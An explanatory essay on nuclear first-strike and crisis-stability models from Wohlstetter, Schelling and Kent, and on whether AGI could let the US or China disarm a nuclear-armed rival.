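# First-strike and crisis-stability models applied to rival states approaching AGI

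## What made nuclear forces tempting to attack, and what removed the temptation?

Nuclear strategists use first-strike and crisis-stability models to judge when a state that fears its rival would do better to attack than to wait. Analysts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have returned to these models since about 2024 because they think the United States or China may come close to building AGI, and the other may consider an attack or sabotage while there is still time.

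AGI is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Strategists worry that either could give a state a decisive advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on its rivals and they could not stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any bid for such dominance, and they compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a commentary on their strategy, objects that they do not explain precisely how the balance of power would break down. The papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all or mainly give more actors destructive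 power. Much of the nuclear reasoning began at RAND, a research institute, some seventy years earlier, with the question of where to base bombers.

### Bombers on the ground

In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND, which worked for it under contract, how its bombers would fare under atomic attack. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) started from the force planned for 1956: about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers (including reconnaissance versions), some 300 larger B-36s and roughly one wing of the new B-52s. A B-47 could hit a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but the bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of the force on 30 bases at home in peacetime and to fly nearly all the combat-ready medium bombers to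 about 70 overseas bases once war broke out. Roughly half of the overseas bases were to be operating bases, to which the bombers would return after each raid.

Wohlstetter and his co-authors compared this plan with several others by looking at the distances from the base to the target, the best points of entry into Soviet air defences, the source of supplies, and the places from which the Soviet Union could attack the base. The last distance undermined the plan, because a base close to the Soviet Union shortened the Soviet bombers' flight as much as the American bombers'.

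Even in the United States the force was vulnerable, because many bases were too close to the edge of the planned radar network for crews to get away in time. The team estimated that a single mass raid with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of US medium bombers if warning was inadequate, but less than 20 per cent if it was adequate. Overseas, warning times were too short for evacuation. About five-sixths of the planned bases there were within 100 miles of the sea, from which submarines might attack, and a small number of bombs would destroy most of the bombers that had survived the raid on the United States.

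Several obvious repairs did poorly in the calculations. The Soviet Union could respond to additional Air Force bases with more bombs, and to aircraft parked farther apart with bigger bombs. Extra fighters, radar and blast protection raised the cost per bomber bought by 30 per cent but lowered the cost per bomber that survived to fight by 35 per cent. That gain vanished as the number of Soviet bombs rose. Flying the whole distance from home with refuelling in the air kept the bombers out of reach, but a campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets would have cost 3.2 times as much as with refuelling on the ground.

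Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended a cheaper way to keep bombers away from bases under attack. The bombers would be based at home, well inside the radar network, and would land overseas only to refuel. They would spend two or three hours at the bases nearest the enemy, so a Soviet raid there would probably miss them. At home, crews would fly the aircraft away on warning, and a statistical count of unidentified aircraft on the radar would trigger the evacuation automatically. The team wanted the trigger set low enough to send the bombers up two or three times a year as an exercise, and it wanted the evacuation plan kept separate from the attack plan.

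All of these figures came from campaigns simulated on paper against a Soviet force that nobody could count, and the team conceded that it had no reliable knowledge of what that force would be in 1956. The recommendation did not depend on any one estimate, because the refuelling system lost few bombers on the ground across a wide range of assumed Soviet strength, while the overseas operating bases did well only if the Soviet Union was weak. The Air Force had already begun moving in this direction, and in the early 1950s it recalled many of its bombers and kept the foreign bases chiefly for refuelling. Wohlstetter never argued for closing those bases, and in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* he told a critic that he regarded them as "indispensable".

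Evacuating aircraft takes hours, but a ballistic missile gives only minutes of warning. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) concluded that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against an intercontinental missile that came with essentially no warning. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) warned the Air Force of the larger danger. In one of its map exercises, set in 1961, 500 Soviet heavy bombers attacked with one-megaton bombs. American radar detected them, on average, more than four hours before they reached the bases, but about 120 got through. Most of the American aircraft survived the first wave, yet only 12 per cent took off ready for combat. Crews, bombs, fuel and aircraft ended up in different places, where a second wave could catch them. The exercise was some way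 short of a worst case, because it used low estimates of Soviet strength and generous ones of American readiness.

The same report gives an early, plain explanation of why such a force is tempting to attack. If the United States had a large but unprotected bomber fleet, a Soviet leader "could win if and only if he struck first". Buying more bombers would not help, since one bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy many modern bombers on a runway. The Air Force planned to spread its bombers over 55 home bases instead of 29, but many of the 55 were outside or barely inside the planned warning system. RAND recommended some fifty measures, including better warning to the south, aircraft shelters and spare airfields, and estimated that they would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence.

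### Why deterrence was not automatic

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued against the view, held in most public writing of the 1950s, that neither side could attack once both had hydrogen bombs. J. Robert Oppenheimer's image of two scorpions in a bottle summed up that view.

Wohlstetter took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that a Russian attack would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere had assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter imagined the bombers at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, and put the chance of one of them surviving an attack at about one in a million. Deterrence therefore depended on the weapons that would survive an attack,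 not the number held before it. Strategists now call the ability to absorb an enemy's first attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage a secure second strike.

For that, a force has to clear six hurdles in succession.

1. It has to run in peacetime, year after year, at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms. Missiles on truck convoys are hard to find, but Wohlstetter expected them to cause grave political trouble on European roads.
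2. It has to survive the attack. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and an intercontinental missile costing perhaps 16 million dollars might eliminate it if nothing protected it. Allowing for missiles that fail or miss, he reckoned the exchange at about ten to one in the attacker's favour.
3. Someone has to decide to retaliate and get the order through. Submarines and airborne bombers are hard to hit and also hard to reach by radio, and the command centres may be gone.
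4. The weapons have to reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission, which in 1958 was still a serious problem for most of the American force.
5. They have to get past fighters and defensive missiles. Small missiles suffer here because they carry fewer decoys.
6. They have to destroy the target in spite of shelters. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of a city of 900,000 without shelters. With good blast shelters the same result would take about 60 weapons, and with deep rock shelters perhaps more than a thousand.

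The losses compound. If each of the last five hurdles stopped three in ten of the weapons that reached it, only about 17 in every hundred would destroy their targets (0.7 to the fifth power is roughly 0.17; the numbers are illustrative, not Wohlstetter's). Money spent on one hurdle also leaves fewer weapons for the others, and a sensible enemy will raise whichever hurdle the force clears worst. The experts Wohlstetter criticised had not allowed for such an enemy. He accused them of relying on "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", meaning mass attacks over the Arctic, straight through the American radar line.

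Wohlstetter's second argument was that an enemy leader could face a greater risk by holding back than by attacking. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If its leaders faced defeat in a regional war, revolt in the satellite states or, as they saw it, an imminent American attack, and if a surprise attack promised to keep their losses below that figure, striking might look like the smaller risk. The argument depends on these conditions. Wohlstetter was writing when American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers ran high, and by 1961 US intelligence had learned that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than expected. That weakens his case that the early 1960s would be dangerous, but it doesn't affect his argument about the six hurdles, which holds for any number of missiles.

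### Pressure on both sides, and its relief

Use-or-lose pressure is the temptation to use a capability now because the enemy may soon destroy it. Wohlstetter described the extreme case, in which either side could destroy the other's society and retaliatory forces with the opening blow. He compared it to a gun duel in a Western, where whoever shoots first is unhurt and shooting first offers the only reasonable hope of survival. Delay is therefore dangerous even for a government that wants no war, and each government knows the other is making the same calculation. Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, wrote in a passage reproduced by the Hudson Institute that when both sides are vulnerable, even a minor crisis or an accident may set off a war through their "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". The blog Isegoria quotes Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work on that fear became the basis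 of the formal models, as saying that no military confrontation is worse than one in which each side believes it will win if it is quick and lose if it is slow.

A vulnerable weapon is more tempting to attack if it can do great harm when used first. Wohlstetter's example was the Thor and Jupiter, intermediate-range missiles that the United States was about to station with its European allies. Their liquid-oxygen fuel would not keep for long in the missile, so crews could not hold them ready to fire. Press reports suggested that they would have no bomb-resistant shelters. The Soviet Union could also deliver perhaps 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield on nearby bases as at intercontinental range. The missiles would therefore probably not survive to retaliate, but they would be formidable in a surprise attack, and Soviet planners could not be sure that the Americans did not intend one. Wohlstetter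 judged that such a force "would tend to provoke rather than to deter general war".

Dispersal, hardening and concealment made a first strike less tempting. Dispersal forced the attacker to spend at least one weapon on every site. On its own it still favoured the attacker, as the ten-to-one figure shows, because an extra base cost more than an extra missile. Hardening raised the number of weapons needed for each site. A missile in an underground silo built to withstand blast would be destroyed only if a warhead landed close by, and early intercontinental missiles were likely to miss by miles. Wohlstetter expected the Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile that the Air Force could shelter, disperse and keep on alert, to do well even against missiles fired from the sea. Concealment protected the Polaris missile, which was carried by submarines that an attacker could not target without knowing where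 they were. Minuteman and Polaris both entered service in the early 1960s.

Wohlstetter would not call either a solution. Polaris was well able to survive an attack, but it was less certain to receive the order to retaliate, because an enemy might jam its radio link or destroy the headquarters that would send it. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* applies the same requirement to all mobile and hardened missiles. Centres of responsible decision must also survive, and the flow of information to and from them must be protected.

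A government whose missiles are protected well enough to survive an attack can wait to find out whether a radar warning is real. The "fail-safe" procedure gave bombers a partial substitute for this protection. Crews took off on a serious but uncertain warning and turned back unless they received a specific order to go on, so if the alarm was false and the radio failed, they still came home. If the rule had been to fly on unless recalled, a single crew that missed the message might have started a war.

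### Safe weapons and exposed cities

Polaris and Minuteman missiles were small and not very accurate. Wohlstetter counted this against them at the sixth hurdle, but it helped stability. If a missile can hit a city but cannot reliably hit a silo, the other side has no reason to fear for its own weapons, and so no reason to fire them early.

Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, argued that weapons may be more stabilising, and less aggressive, if they can retaliate against civilians but cannot attack the enemy's forces, a conclusion he admitted was odd. He compared a standoff between two such forces to an exchange of hostages, and wrote that "inhumane" weapons "acquire virtue" because they tempt neither side to strike first. Anything that threatens the other side's weapons puts its leaders under pressure to use them before they are destroyed. Protecting one's own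 population can also be destabilising, because a government that expects its cities to survive retaliation has less reason to fear it, and its rival will notice. Wohlstetter's figures suggest that devastating a city by retaliation might take twelve times as many weapons if its inhabitants had good shelters. Strategists later used the term mutual assured destruction (MAD) for the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first.

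The same reasoning can overturn ordinary ideas about disarmament. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling considered a treaty limiting both sides' missiles and asked how many the defender would have left after a surprise attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target and that the defender needs ten surviving missiles to retaliate. With 20 missiles a side, a one-for-one attack leaves ten. If the attacker has hidden 20 more, it can fire two at each target and leave five, too few to retaliate. With 200 a side, a one-for-one attack leaves 100, and 20 hidden missiles reduce that only to 95. Deep cuts can therefore increase the incentive to cheat. Wohlstetter had similarly warned two years earlier that if both sides abolished their strategic weapons, a violator could gain an overwhelming advantage by concealing even a few.

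He accepted only part of the paradox. He agreed that no defence would protect cities against a carefully planned surprise attack, but a war might also start by accident, with a smaller and clumsier first wave. In that case, shelters, air defences and strikes on the attacker's remaining forces might raise the number of survivors from 50 million to 120 million, and he thought it quite wrong to dismiss that. The disagreement depends on which war one thinks more likely. Exposed cities help to prevent a deliberate attack but add to the deaths in an accidental war, and the shelters that would reduce those deaths might make a deliberate attack slightly more thinkable.

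### Preemptive and preventive attack

A preemptive attack is one a state makes because it believes its enemy is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields on 5 June 1967. Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran, and Israel's leaders expected war. Historians still argue over whether Egypt intended to attack, but the definition depends on what the attacker believes.

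A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when it expects no attack now. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor before it began operating. Iraq had no bomb, and Israel acted because of what the reactor might allow Iraq to build in later years.

In the 1950s, some Americans proposed preemption as the answer to the growing vulnerability of U.S. bombers. RAND's 1956 report objected that major decisions in the American system need time and wide consultation, which endanger secrecy and surprise. It also objected that intelligence could at most answer "perhaps" when asked whether the Soviet Union was going to attack, because a government can call off its preparations until the last moment. The signs might even mean that Soviet forces were bracing for an American attack. Protecting the bombers would allow a leader to wait when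 he might otherwise have to act on "perhaps".

Preventive war would not have spared the United States the need for a protected force, because it would have needed one to deter a Soviet strike while it prepared to attack. Protecting a rival's forces weakens the motive for preventive war by ensuring that an attack would bring retaliation, although it does not stop the rival from growing stronger. Until the rival has built its protected force, that deterrent is missing, so a state that expects this to take two more years has a reason to strike within that time. An attack on an unfinished AGI project would be preventive in the same sense, since its purpose would be to stop the rival from completing something it does not yet have.

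## How do the nuclear models measure the pressure to strike first?

Wohlstetter explained why a vulnerable force is tempting to attack, but he did not calculate how strongly a leader must suspect an attack before striking first looks better than waiting. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined a harder version of that question, whether two rational governments could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted.

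Schelling (1980) begins a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may guess this and shoot first. Schelling wondered whether a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself could grow as each side considered what the other feared. He called this a "multiplier" effect, borrowing the economists' word for a small change that sets off further changes in the same direction.

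### The threshold for striking

Suppose a government in a crisis has to choose between striking now and waiting. Let its loss be 0 if there is peace, F if it strikes first, and S if it is struck first. Let p be its own estimate of the chance that the other side is about to strike.

If it strikes, it pays F. If it waits, it pays S with probability p and nothing with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays p × S. Striking therefore looks better when p × S is greater than F, which is the same as

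p > F/S.

Suppose, for illustration, that a leader's loss is S = 100 if the other side strikes first and F = 80 if the leader does. The threshold is then 0.8, so a leader who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of an imminent attack should wait. If the other side's forces become easier to destroy on the ground and F drops to 20, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the same leader should attack. The threshold falls because striking first now avoids more of the loss, even though being struck first is no worse than before and the enemy is no more hostile.

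The formula assumes for simplicity that a state that strikes first loses the same amount whether or not the enemy was about to attack, but a strike would prevent less damage if the enemy's bombers were already in the air. Schelling's more general rule weighs the loss from attacking by mistake against the loss from failing to attack when one should have, and it reduces to F/S when F is the same in both cases. The threshold applies only to preemptive attack, because p is the chance that the enemy is about to attack. A state considering a preventive attack on a rival's AGI project would have to weigh a later danger.

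### Does fear feed on itself?

Each government's estimate of p depends partly on what it thinks the other government is estimating. Schelling modeled this with a game in which each side chooses whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets 1. If only one attacks, it gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. If both attack, each gets 0. Peace is the best outcome for both, so two calm players who understand each other will not attack.

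He then gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not. The cause might be an accident or an irrational leader, or the analyst might have misjudged what that side wants. Both sides know these chances. The table shows the value of waiting and of striking for each state, if the other has decided to wait.

| Chance of an irrational attack | State A: wait / strike | State B: wait / strike | Outcome |
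|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.2, B 0.2 | 0.64 / 0.40 | 0.64 / 0.40 | Both wait |
| A 0.2, B 0.8 | −0.14 / 0.10 | 0.46 / 0.40 | Both strike |
| A 0.8, B 0.8 | 0.04 / 0.10 | 0.04 / 0.10 | Both strike |

In the middle row, B is the erratic state, but it would do better to wait. A would do better to attack, because B is so likely to attack by mistake. B can work this out, so it attacks too, and each ends up with 0. With these payoffs, the game becomes unstable once either side's chance of an irrational attack passes 0.5.

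Below that limit, however, fear does not add to the danger. If neither side has enough reason to attack because of the other's irrationality alone, each can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear. Schelling got the same answer when he let the players move in turn. Either one side has sufficient cause to attack at the outset and war is certain, or the danger stays at the level set by accident and irrationality. Modest fears therefore do not grow step by step into war between two rational governments that stay calm and know the same facts.

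In this game, a state can be better off without the ability to achieve surprise, provided its rival can see that it lacks that ability. Suppose B's chance of an irrational attack is 0.6. Leaving aside A's own mistakes, waiting is worth 0.1 to A and striking is worth 0.2, so A strikes, B anticipates it, and both get 0. If A could not achieve surprise, striking would be worth 0 and A would wait. Schelling compared the two states to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

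Fear compounds if people respond to danger by becoming more likely to attack, rather than by deciding once whether to attack. A nervous householder with his finger on the trigger is one example. Schelling's military example is a warning system, which can mistake an aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an aircraft. For a given budget, a commander who wants fewer missed attacks has to accept more false alarms. In Schelling's model, a false alarm leads to a real attack because the side that receives it believes it is retaliating.

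A government that grows more afraid will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more dangerous to its rival. The rival then does the same. Suppose, for illustration, that each side starts with a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake and adds half a percentage point for every point it sees in the other's chance. The two settle at 4 per cent each. If each adds nine-tenths of a point, they settle at 20 per cent. If each adds a full point or more, they never settle. Schelling's condition for a stable balance is that the product of the two sides' rates of response is less than 1.

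Both sides would be safer if both waited for better evidence of an attack, but an agreement to do so would be hard to enforce because inspectors cannot observe how long a commander will wait to be sure. Schelling therefore preferred measures that the other side could see, such as forces poorly suited to surprise attack, or money from the richer side to improve the poorer side's warning system. He added that a technical improvement could backfire if it led a government to accept more false alarms than before.

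### From missiles to an index

Schelling invented his payoffs, so applying the threshold to real forces required estimates of what striking first and striking second would cost. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general working at RAND, made such estimates in the 1980s. In a memoir that RAND published in 2008, he wrote that the usual test of deterrence had bothered him. Analysts compared the cost to Soviet leaders of attacking with the zero cost of leaving things as they were, so attacking always looked foolish. Kent thought that in a crisis a leader might instead compare the cost of attacking with the cost of going second multiplied by the chance that the enemy would strike. F/S is based on this comparison, made for both sides at once.

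*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability as the condition in which neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. Kent and Thaler developed the full four-step method in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989).

1. **Simulate the attack.** The side that strikes first aims at the other's nuclear weapons, beginning with those that give the best return: submarines in port, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in hardened silos. Hunting for submarines at sea gives the worst return. The analyst records how many weapons each side has left.
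2. **Convert weapons into damage.** Each side uses its remaining weapons against what the other values, which Kent took to be population, war industry, forces for regional wars and national leadership. The most valuable targets go first, so each further weapon does less harm. He estimated that 2,000 weapons would destroy about 80 per cent of American value but only about 55 per cent of Soviet value, which was less concentrated.
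3. **Calculate the cost.** A side's cost is the share of its own value destroyed plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's value left standing. If both lose 70 per cent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79. Peace costs 0, and no realistic war can match that.
4. **Combine the costs.** For each side the analyst divides the cost of going first by the cost of going second, and then multiplies the two ratios together.

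An index of 1 means that neither side lowers its cost by striking first, and an index of 0 means that one side could strike first at no cost.

Suppose, as an invented example, that whoever strikes first destroys 80 per cent of the other side's value and loses 60 per cent of its own. The cost of going first is 0.66 and the cost of going second is 0.92, a ratio of about 0.72. If the two sides are alike, the index is about 0.5. If the attacker instead loses only 10 per cent, the costs are 0.16 and 1.07, the ratio is about 0.15 and the index is about 0.02. Each ratio is an F/S threshold, so a leader would need to think an enemy attack about 72 per cent likely before striking in the first case, but only about 15 per cent likely in the second.

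The index multiplies the two sides' ratios, so it may not show which side is tempted to strike first. Two ratios of 0.5 give 0.25, and so do ratios of 0.25 and 1, but in the second case one government has a strong reason to strike first and the other has none. Kent used the index mainly to compare alternative forces and did not treat any single value as a measure of absolute safety.

### What Kent found

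Kent and his colleagues judged that the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s were fairly stable. Even on an ordinary day, each side had enough protected weapons to make a first strike a poor way of limiting damage. They also found that larger arsenals did not reduce first-strike stability as long as both sides kept a large force that the other could not target, and that arms cuts could reduce it. For example, a treaty that cut the number of submarines without increasing the share at sea would remove some of the safest weapons. They recommended that any reductions go together with better-protected basing.

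Kent found that some cheating on arms treaties could be stabilising, a result he and his co-authors chose not to emphasise. If each side knew that the other had hidden missiles but not where they were, those missiles would be sure to survive. Schelling warned that hidden missiles could make a surprise attack succeed once treaties had cut both sides to low numbers, but he was describing an attack on a small, exposed force. In Kent's case, both sides have hidden forces and know it.

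Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, applied the method to nationwide missile defences and concluded that they would generally weaken stability. A defence may work badly against a full attack but well against the few missiles left after a first strike, so it helps the attacker most. They thought a limited defence might stop an accidental launch or a small attack by a third country without weakening stability, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed to them to exceed that limit.

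Kent argued that sending submarines to sea and readying bombers protects them, so both sides have less to gain from striking. He recommended that leaders come to regard early alerts as stabilising, although many people assume that alerts make war more likely. His calculation is sound for the forces, but it leaves out Schelling's false alarms, which are likely to become more dangerous when crews are ready to launch and expect an attack. An alert can raise both p and the threshold it has to pass. Kent preferred forces that are safe every day without an order to protect them, which avoids this problem.

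### What the index leaves out

Kent separated first-strike stability from crisis stability because he thought only first-strike stability could be calculated. Crisis stability also depends on psychological stress, ambiguous or false information, and whether leaders read the enemy's intentions correctly, none of which he believed anyone could quantify. A crisis might get out of hand for many reasons, and his narrower aim was for governments to ensure that the design of their nuclear forces was not a leading one.

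The index therefore estimates F/S but not p. Two crises with identical forces have the same index, even if a radar in one of them has just reported incoming missiles. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989), also written for RAND, approached the subject through models of how people make decisions.

Some of the choices inside the index also involve judgement. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, used a simpler model of two identical missile forces in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (1997). Each side has 1,000 missiles with three warheads apiece and 1,000 other targets of value, and each warhead has a 0.6 chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. The attacker does best by aiming about 70 per cent of its warheads at missiles. About 15 per cent of the victim's missiles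 then survive, carrying some 440 warheads, while the attacker still has 900 for other targets. The ratio of the two costs is about 0.6, which would become 0.36 in Kent's index with two identical sides. With one warhead on each missile, the ratio is close to 1 because the attacker uses up more missiles than it can expect to destroy.

Canavan found that the ratio for the three-warhead force hardly changed when he varied the weight on damage to the enemy, so Kent's choice of 0.3 may matter little there. The choice of index matters more. An analyst can divide the two costs, subtract one from the other, or use only the cost of going second, as analyses based on mutual assured destruction and some Russian ones do. Dividing and subtracting generally give similar answers, but the cost of going second alone often gives a very different one, so two governments could disagree about whether the same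 missiles were stable. Canavan also conceded that a more detailed account of the costs would require knowledge of each side's preferences and priorities that nobody has.

### A first-strike advantage without a war

A low index means that going first has a large advantage. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, showed that this advantage does not necessarily make war likely in a serious crisis. He began with the usual argument that a government may attack as the least bad choice if it thinks war is likely enough, even if a first strike cannot prevent terrible retaliation. He then studied games in which going first has an advantage but the crisis is completely stable, meaning that neither side ever attacks. He identified four general conditions that together ensure this stability, and argued that strategists had focused too narrowly on the first-strike advantage, which was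 only one of several interacting factors.

A small example, much simpler than Powell's games, shows how such a result is possible. Two states in a dispute take turns. A state loses 20 if it strikes first and 100 if it is struck first, so the threshold is only 0.2. On the last turn, state B must either strike or give way, and it gives way because it then loses only 10. State A, moving earlier, can foresee this, so its estimate of p is zero and it has no reason to strike, however large the advantage of striking first.

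If striking first costs only 5, B would rather strike than give way. A foresees this and strikes at once. The same happens if striking still costs 20 but giving way costs 30, perhaps because B's government would fall. Whether war breaks out depends on how the cost of striking compares with the cost of giving way, and the F/S formula has no term for giving way.

The example also assumes that war starts only when somebody decides to start it. If a false alarm could launch B's missiles, A's estimate of p would no longer be zero, and with a threshold of 0.2, a fairly modest risk of accident would make A strike. The danger here comes from the possible accident, and the advantage of going first reduces how much of that danger leaders can tolerate. This is also the best defence of Kent's index against Powell's criticism, because governments can't easily remove misunderstanding from a crisis, but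 they can choose forces that make misunderstanding less likely to end in an attack.

### The inputs

All of these calculations need forces that an analyst can count. *Stability* (1958), a top-secret American paper on how to judge inspection systems meant to guard against surprise attack, already used a mathematical model of one missile force attacking another. Canavan's version uses the number of missiles, the number of warheads on each and the chance that a warhead destroys its target. By the 1980s each superpower had a good idea of these figures for the other, because silos, submarines and bombers are large enough for satellites to photograph.

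The analyst also needs to know the damage well enough to give F and S a definite meaning, and both governments have to see them in roughly the same way. Nuclear tests had shown what a warhead of a given size does to a building or a silo, so planners could draw curves like Kent's with some confidence, although the value of what would be lost remained a matter of judgement. The value of peace has to be known too, since every cost in these models is relative to it.

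Finally, the analyst must know the order of moves. Going first has to be a distinct event that both sides would recognise, and the model has to specify who can act next and what each side knows when it acts. In Kent's calculation, one side attacks and the other retaliates with what is left. In Schelling's warning model, neither side can be sure that the other has not already launched, so fear compounds. In the example of the two disputing states, A is safe because it knows that B has not yet moved and what B will do when its turn comes. If A did not know whose turn it was, or how many turns remained, it could not work backwards from the end, and its estimate of p would be a guess.

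## Could AGI give one state an advantage that a nuclear-armed rival could not answer?

Kent and Canavan could calculate the advantage of striking first because the missiles already existed. Fear of a rival's AGI rests on the claim that the first state to reach it could disarm its rivals or survive their retaliation, using forces that nobody has built. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) distinguishes two outcomes. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have far better drones or a cyberweapon that can wreck a rival's infrastructure, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Only a state with a "strategic monopoly" has a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, because it has escaped retaliation as well.

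The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI will give any state such an advantage. His *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in RAND's 2025 volume, covers everything from current AI to superintelligence. Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist invasion depended on the size of its army and economy. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares older great-power conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins. He compares nuclear crises to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about what is at stake can outbid a stronger opponent.

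In his view AGI would undo this only if it enabled a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say a state could also prevent retaliation by disabling the networks that carry the order to retaliate.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the opposing case. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for the side that retaliates, and Pimpale lists six for the attacker, who must clear them all at once. The attacker has to keep the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost rather than physics has kept these goals out of reach, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the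 mid-2030s.

### How much can an attacker miss?

A state can lose most of its nuclear weapons and still retaliate, because a single surviving submarine may be able to destroy dozens of cities. As an illustration, if a rival has six submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all six is about 74 per cent (0.95 to the sixth power). If the attacker must also destroy 100 mobile launchers, with a 99 per cent chance for each, the chance of destroying every submarine and launcher falls to about 27 per cent. These figures assume that misses are independent, but a shared fault, such as a sensor that mistakes decoys for launchers, could cause many at once.

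Fearon argues that no leader could trust such estimates, because a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps and nobody can rehearse it at full scale. Air traffic controllers can learn from running their system every day, but a first strike happens once. AGI might produce better simulations, but without real data nobody could tell whether they were more accurate or badly misleading.

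An improvement in first-strike capability can matter even if it falls well short of a perfect strike. Fearon accepts that AGI might reduce the damage an attacker should expect from retaliation if the victim does not change its forces. That would lower the threshold F/S, so a weaker suspicion of an enemy attack would be enough to make striking look better. Fearon still considers a premeditated attack unlikely. He worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis, which is the case the threshold describes.

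### Submarines, mobile launchers and silos

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes three ways AI could undermine mutual assured destruction: intelligence good enough to locate warheads, missiles and submarines; autonomous weapons; and military decisions that AI makes or speeds up.

Pimpale describes how an attacker might search for submarines and mobile launchers. In some conditions, satellite radar can detect a moving submarine's surface wake, even at night or through cloud. Satellites with lasers might find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Neither kind of satellite could follow a submarine continuously, so the attacker would need underwater drones to track each one until the strike. The same radar satellites would look for mobile launchers, which China and Russia have and the United States does not. All of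 this would have to work across whole oceans and countries at once, because the attacker must destroy every target within minutes.

A recent study suggests how hard it would be to find submarines with another sensor, an antineutrino detector. A submarine's reactor emits antineutrinos, particles that seawater doesn't absorb and the crew can't shield. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (Hallsjö, 2026) models a 20,000-tonne detector in the middle of the Strait of Gibraltar, treated as a channel six kilometres wide. If a submarine with a 100-megawatt reactor passed as far from the detector as possible, the detector would register on average 1.6 particles from the reactor and 0.1 from other sources over six hours. An alarm set to go off at two particles would catch the submarine 51 per cent of the time. A navy would need about 133 such detectors for similar performance across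 the 800 kilometres between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A submarine can also slow down, and in the main model halving its speed cuts the signal to a quarter. This is a first estimate by one independent researcher, and it assumes that submarines travel in straight lines at constant speed. It covers only one detection method, so it doesn't rule out the others.

The defender can make the search harder, and Fearon lists decoys, bombers that stay in the air and hidden stores of weapons as ways to do so. He also cites Edward Geist's argument that combining data from so many sensors may be a problem no computer can solve in the time available, and that decoys can make the problem arbitrarily harder. One of Fearon's correspondents suggested keeping missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, which would shut out enemy drones, though not satellites. John Shanahan, a retired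 American general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to find submerged submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

Recent wars show that exposed forces are already vulnerable. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran, which significantly reduced Iran's ability to launch ballistic missiles, and Ukraine's attacks on Russian strategic bombers. Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. Israel could bear this because the warheads were conventional, but nuclear warheads would have been catastrophic. CSIS concludes that China, which has concentrated on building silos, is more vulnerable to a disarming strike in the near term than its warhead count suggests.

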